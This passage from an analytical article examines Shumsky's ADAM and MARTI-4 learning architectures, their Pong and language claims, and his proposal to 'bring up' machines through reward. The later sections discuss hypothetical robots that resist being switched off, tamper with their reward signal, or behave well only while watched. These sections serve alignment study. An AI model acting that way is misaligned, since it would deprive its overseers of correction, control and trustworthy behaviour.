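| Random moves | −20.9 |
| Sarsa | −19 |
| MARTI-4 | −15.8 |
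| Human | −3 |
| UCT | 21 |

MARTI-4 lost by roughly 21 to 5, which is better than random play and the older Sarsa program but far worse than a human player. UCT won every point with a tree search that tries out future moves in a copy of the game. Shumsky wanted to replace this kind of step-by-step search. The table leaves out DQN, a deep network that had learned Atari games by 2013. Pivovarov and Shumsky write that a program with two layers can hardly be compared with DQN.

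They attribute the modest result to the small number of layers, which let MARTI-4 look only two or three steps ahead. Fully predicting the paddle's movement requires knowing the last 18 actions, so the short horizon plausibly hurt its play. But they report no run with one layer or with three, and the program did not improve significantly after the first 500 games.

The design of MARTI-4's two layers is a further problem for this explanation. In Deep Control the upper layer should work on a longer time scale, because it receives chains of events from below. In MARTI-4 the lower layer forms no chains. It passes up one symbol per step, and each upper module combines the symbols of three lower modules with the current move. The second layer gives the program a wider view of the present moment and can store chains of up to four steps, but it runs at the same pace as the first, so MARTI-4 does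 not test the hierarchy of time scales.

Pivovarov and Shumsky also say that the surprise reward "significantly improves" learning, but they report no run with the reward switched off, so its contribution is unknown. The vote could account for much of the improvement, since the program did not work properly without the vote.

### The multi-layer version

Shumsky and his MIPT colleague Oleg Baskov described ADAM again at the 2023 AGI conference. Their paper has much more mathematics than the 2022 one but no new experimental results. They write that they had tested the single-layer version on CartPole, MountainCar and similar problems. They were then testing a version with several layers on language, where a person can easily inspect what each layer has learned: words in the first, phrases in the second, sentences in the third. They promised the results in a separate article.

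According to Shumsky and Baskov, ADAM could learn from about a gigabyte of text an hour on one processor, which would take it through the 1.2 terabytes they give for GPT-3's training data in 50 days. Extra layers would add little time, because each has fewer units to process than the one before. If words average five characters, the second layer has a fifth as many units as the first. Shumsky and Baskov concluded that their language models were much cheaper than deep networks. That comparison requires models of similar quality, but they reported neither a sample of ADAM's writing nor a measure of how well it predicts text. Counting which strings follow which has always taken little computation. They also expected ADAM to learn conversation easily, because it has a value function at its core, but described no conversations.

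Shumsky hoped the architecture would become the basis for robots' operating systems and for specialised chips for their "artificial brains". People would direct such a robot by changing its rewards, which also raises safety questions. The only application under way in 2022 was an automated stock-trading system that MIPT was developing with ADAM's code. Shumsky published no trading results in that paper.

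The promised article on language does not seem to have appeared. No other group is known to have replicated ADAM or MARTI-4, and detailed criticism is hard to find. Math-Net.Ru lists four citations of the 2022 paper on ADAM.

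## Shumsky's views on AGI and its risks

Shumsky built ADAM as a step towards AGI, and in the early 2020s he also wrote about how he thought people should direct such a machine. He was then working at MIPT's laboratory for cognitive architectures. In 2022 he described its aim as an artificial psyche that would let robots plan their own way to a given goal and adapt when circumstances change. Part of the funding came from an MIPT centre under the National Technology Initiative, a Russian state programme for new technologies.

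In the same year, a Russian journal on intelligent systems printed Shumsky's report on brain-inspired architectures among its plenary reports, which suggests some standing among Russian researchers. He ended his 2019 talk at OpenTalks.AI, a Russian AI conference, with a slide inviting listeners to join the work. The latest dated sign of his research is the paper he and Baskov published at the AGI conference in Stockholm in June 2023. No publication or post from 2024 to 2026 has been found, so it is uncertain whether he still works at MIPT.

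Other Russian researchers are trying to build an artificial psyche. In *Computational Concept of the Psyche*, Kolonin and Krykov (2026), like Shumsky, treat the psyche as an operating system and expect AGI to come from an agent that learns by experience. Unlike Shumsky, who started from the anatomy of the brain, they start from an agent's needs and ask which action would satisfy them with the fewest resources and the least risk.

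In a 2022 paper, Shumsky repeated his view from the 2018 talk that existing AI systems each imitated one narrow human ability and that AGI would have to unite them. AI systems are no longer so narrow, since a single language model can now write software, prove theorems and translate. He expected thinking machines to create a mass market for robots that learn, unlike present robots, which people program. He gave no date for this and proposed no regulation in the paper. In their 2023 paper, Shumsky and Baskov discussed language models mostly in terms of cost, because they expected ADAM to learn from text far more cheaply.

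### An upbringing for machines

Alpina Non-Fiction published Shumsky's popular book *Vospitanie mashin* in late 2021, around the time he submitted the ADAM paper. English translations of the title tend to lose its contrast with *mashinnoe obuchenie*, the Russian term for "machine learning". *Obuchenie* means teaching or training, as in a skill, while *vospitanie* means bringing up a child with the aim of raising a decent person.

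Alpina's summary of the book, which Lismio reproduces, outlines Shumsky's argument but does not explain how he defends each step. The objections below therefore apply to the outline, and he may answer some of them in the book.

He begins with the history of technological eras and claims that machine intelligence marks the start of a new one, with a new digital economy. The ADAM paper suggests one way this could happen. A robot that learns could move from one job to another without the new programming that a fixed-program robot needs each time, so it would compete with people for many more kinds of work.

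Shumsky then warns that this revolution, like any other, carries risks. It could cause instability within and between countries, and individuals and humanity as a whole may lose control over their own destiny. These dangers can arise even if machines work as instructed. Robots could put people out of work or give one state a military lead over its rivals, and people could hand over decisions one at a time and eventually forget how to make them.

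Shumsky concludes from these risks that an artificial mind should be as close as possible to the human mind in its social instincts and humanistic values. This is a reasonable answer to the danger of a capable machine with no concern for people. It does much less to reduce the other risks, since a machine with humanistic values can still do a worker's job for less money.

The conclusion also depends on the assumption that human social instincts would make a machine safe. These instincts include a desire for status and loyalty to one's own group, which easily becomes hostility to outsiders. People with these instincts can live together partly because no single person is much stronger than everyone else. A machine that thinks faster than people and can copy itself would not face the same check.

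Shumsky could fairly reply that he wants machines to have social instincts and humanistic values, not the whole of human nature, and that a good upbringing strengthens some tendencies at the expense of others. But then likeness to humans is no longer the standard, and somebody has to choose which human traits the machine should have. People disagree about that. Kolonin and Krykov sort human needs into levels, from the individual and the family up to the "national and civilizational", and accept that different people rank them differently. If rival states each teach machines their own values, they could add to the international instability that Shumsky fears.

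Finally, Shumsky calls for a practical programme to form a human-like artificial psyche, and for a new science of machine education. This follows naturally from his technical work on Deep Control, in which nobody writes rules of behaviour because the system learns every pattern from its own dealings with the world. A designer therefore has no obvious place to put a rule against harming people. Values would have to be learned as skills are, through experience and reward.

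### Free will and steering by reward

In the ADAM paper, Shumsky writes that one can say such a system has free will, because it carries out only its own plans, which it forms in its top, "motivational" layer. To get it to work on a particular task, people change its motivation by raising the reward for that task instead of giving it orders.

Many philosophers hold that an action can be free even if it has causes, provided that it comes from the agent's own motives. Shumsky's criterion for free will is of this kind, but it is easy to meet. AlphaZero meets it because it plays only moves it has chosen itself. The single-layer version of ADAM that learned to balance a pole also meets it, because its one layer was both the top and the bottom of the hierarchy.

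The philosopher Harry Frankfurt set a stricter condition for free will in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). He argued that people can have desires about their desires, as when a smoker craves a cigarette but wishes the craving would go away. To have free will, a person must be able to act on the desire they want to act on. ADAM values whatever has brought reward, and no part of the program evaluates whether those things are good to value. Children gradually learn to question their own values, and it is hard to see how an upbringing in humanistic values could succeed without this ability.

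The practical half of the claim, that rewards can take the place of orders, also runs into difficulties. Suppose that a household robot can either tidy a room or recharge, and that it values tidying at 2 and recharging at 3. Its owner wants a tidier house and raises the reward for tidying from 2 to 5. Under the SARSA rule, which Shumsky gives as the simplest way for the system to learn values, the value of tidying changes only when the robot actually tidies. With a learning rate of 0.1 and no later rewards to consider, the value after n rounds of tidying is

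V = 5 − 3 × 0.9ⁿ.

This passes 3 on the fourth round. But the robot has no reason to begin the first round while recharging still looks better, so it may never discover that the reward has changed. The owner has to prompt it, or wait for it to try tidying while exploring.

Habit makes things worse, because the 2023 Planner weights each option's value by how often the robot has chosen it before. If the robot has recharged three times out of four in this situation, recharging scores 0.75 × 3 = 2.25, while tidying scores only 0.25 × 5 = 1.25, even after the robot has fully learned the new reward. The owner would have to raise the reward above 9 or make the robot tidy so often that the probabilities change. The second method resembles bringing up a child, since parents also rely on repetition until a habit forms. A better learning rule could shorten the process, but someone who needs a robot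 to stop immediately cannot wait for it to learn and would want a command or an off switch.

Kolonin and Krykov's approach suggests a quicker way to steer an agent. They describe an agent's situation partly by a list of separate needs, each with a priority that can change. Suppose tidying adds 4 to the owner's comfort and uses 3 units of the robot's energy, while waiting adds 1 to comfort and uses no energy. With equal priorities, both options score 1. If the owner doubles the priority of comfort, tidying scores 8 − 3 = 5 and waiting scores 2, so the robot tidies. It doesn't have to relearn anything first, because it already knows how each action affects each need.

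Kolonin and Krykov's design, however, brings a different risk because it puts the agent's survival among its basic needs. A robot that needs to survive has a reason to resist anyone who wants to switch it off. Shumsky's 2022 design includes no such need, but a robot built on it might still come to resist being switched off if it learned that it earns no rewards while it is off.

Shumsky worries in the book that people will lose control over their future, yet in the paper he proposes machines that take no orders. These positions are consistent only if rewards give people enough control, or if the machines' values are good enough that people need less control.

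As long as people can adjust the machine's rewards, anyone with access can undo a careful upbringing by rewarding cruelty instead of kindness. If people give up that access once the machine seems mature, they depend entirely on the upbringing having worked. Parents accept this risk with their children, but a grown child is about as powerful as other adults, and humanity's safety doesn't usually depend on how one child turns out.

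### What the pupil learns

In Deep Control, the reward is the reading of one sensor, which the program treats separately from the others. A robot that found a way to raise this reading directly, for instance by pressing the owner's reward button, would get more reward without doing its work. Animals can do the same. In 1954 the psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner gave rats a lever that sent a current into certain parts of their brains, and some of the rats pressed it hundreds of times an hour. Later research linked the effect to dopamine. Shumsky models ADAM's reward signal on the brain's dopamine system, so a faithful copy could have the same weakness.

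A pupil may also learn to please the teacher without absorbing the lesson. A child who tidies up only for pocket money behaves just like one who cares about the house, until the money stops. ADAM's learning rule cannot distinguish between the two, because it uses the amount of reward that followed an action, not the teacher's reason for giving it.

This is a serious problem for Shumsky's proposal, because reward is the only means of steering he describes in the paper. A robot that had learned to satisfy whoever controls the reward would look well brought up while that person was watching. Its teachers would discover the problem only when it could get the reward some other way, or when nobody was there to give one.

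Shumsky cites *Reward is Enough* (2021) for his view that learning from reward comes closest to the definition of AGI. In that paper, David Silver and colleagues propose that the pursuit of reward could be sufficient to produce intelligence. Shumsky also cites Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019), but only for a remark about planning. The book is mainly about how to keep control of machines more capable than people. Russell recommends building machines that are uncertain about what people want and learn it from how people behave. Such a machine has a reason to accept correction, because an attempt to correct it is evidence that it has misunderstood. Shumsky does not discuss this idea in the ADAM paper, or what happens if a robot tampers with its reward.

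The case for *vospitanie* over drill is strongest in situations that nobody foresaw. Drilling a robot on a list of forbidden acts gives it no guidance about acts that are not on the list, whereas a robot that had learned why its teachers forbade those acts, for instance because they frighten people, could recognise and avoid a new way of frightening people. Deep Control has some means of supporting this, because its upper layers give similar codes to actions that the robot uses in similar circumstances, so a lesson about one action could carry over to others.

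But the codes depend on what the robot does before and after an action, which can be a poor guide to right and wrong. If the wrong medicine does its harm only days later, giving it looks much the same as giving the right one, and the robot might value the two alike. A machine could therefore learn to act humanely in the situations its teachers thought of and behave quite differently elsewhere.

Teaching the reasons for good conduct also requires a pupil that understands explanations, and ADAM, as described in the 2022 paper, learns values only from a numerical reward. A robot that receives −1 for taking something from a child cannot tell whether the objection was to taking things, upsetting children or being seen. A teacher could explain this in a sentence, but using rewards alone would require many more examples, such as taking a toy with permission or taking one when the child is away.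 The language experiments that Shumsky and Baskov had under way in 2023 might have helped ADAM learn from explanations, but they described the experiments as a test of the architecture, not as moral education.

Deep Control may make it easier to check what a machine has learned. It stores counts and values separately for each morpheme, so a researcher could look up the value of any one of them. In the bottom layer, the researcher could also play a morpheme back and watch which movements it produces. The higher layers would be harder to read, because each symbol there stands for an unnamed group of actions that the program uses in similar circumstances. To find out whether a robot has learned to value deceiving its owner, someone would first have to work out which of its symbols, if any, means deception.
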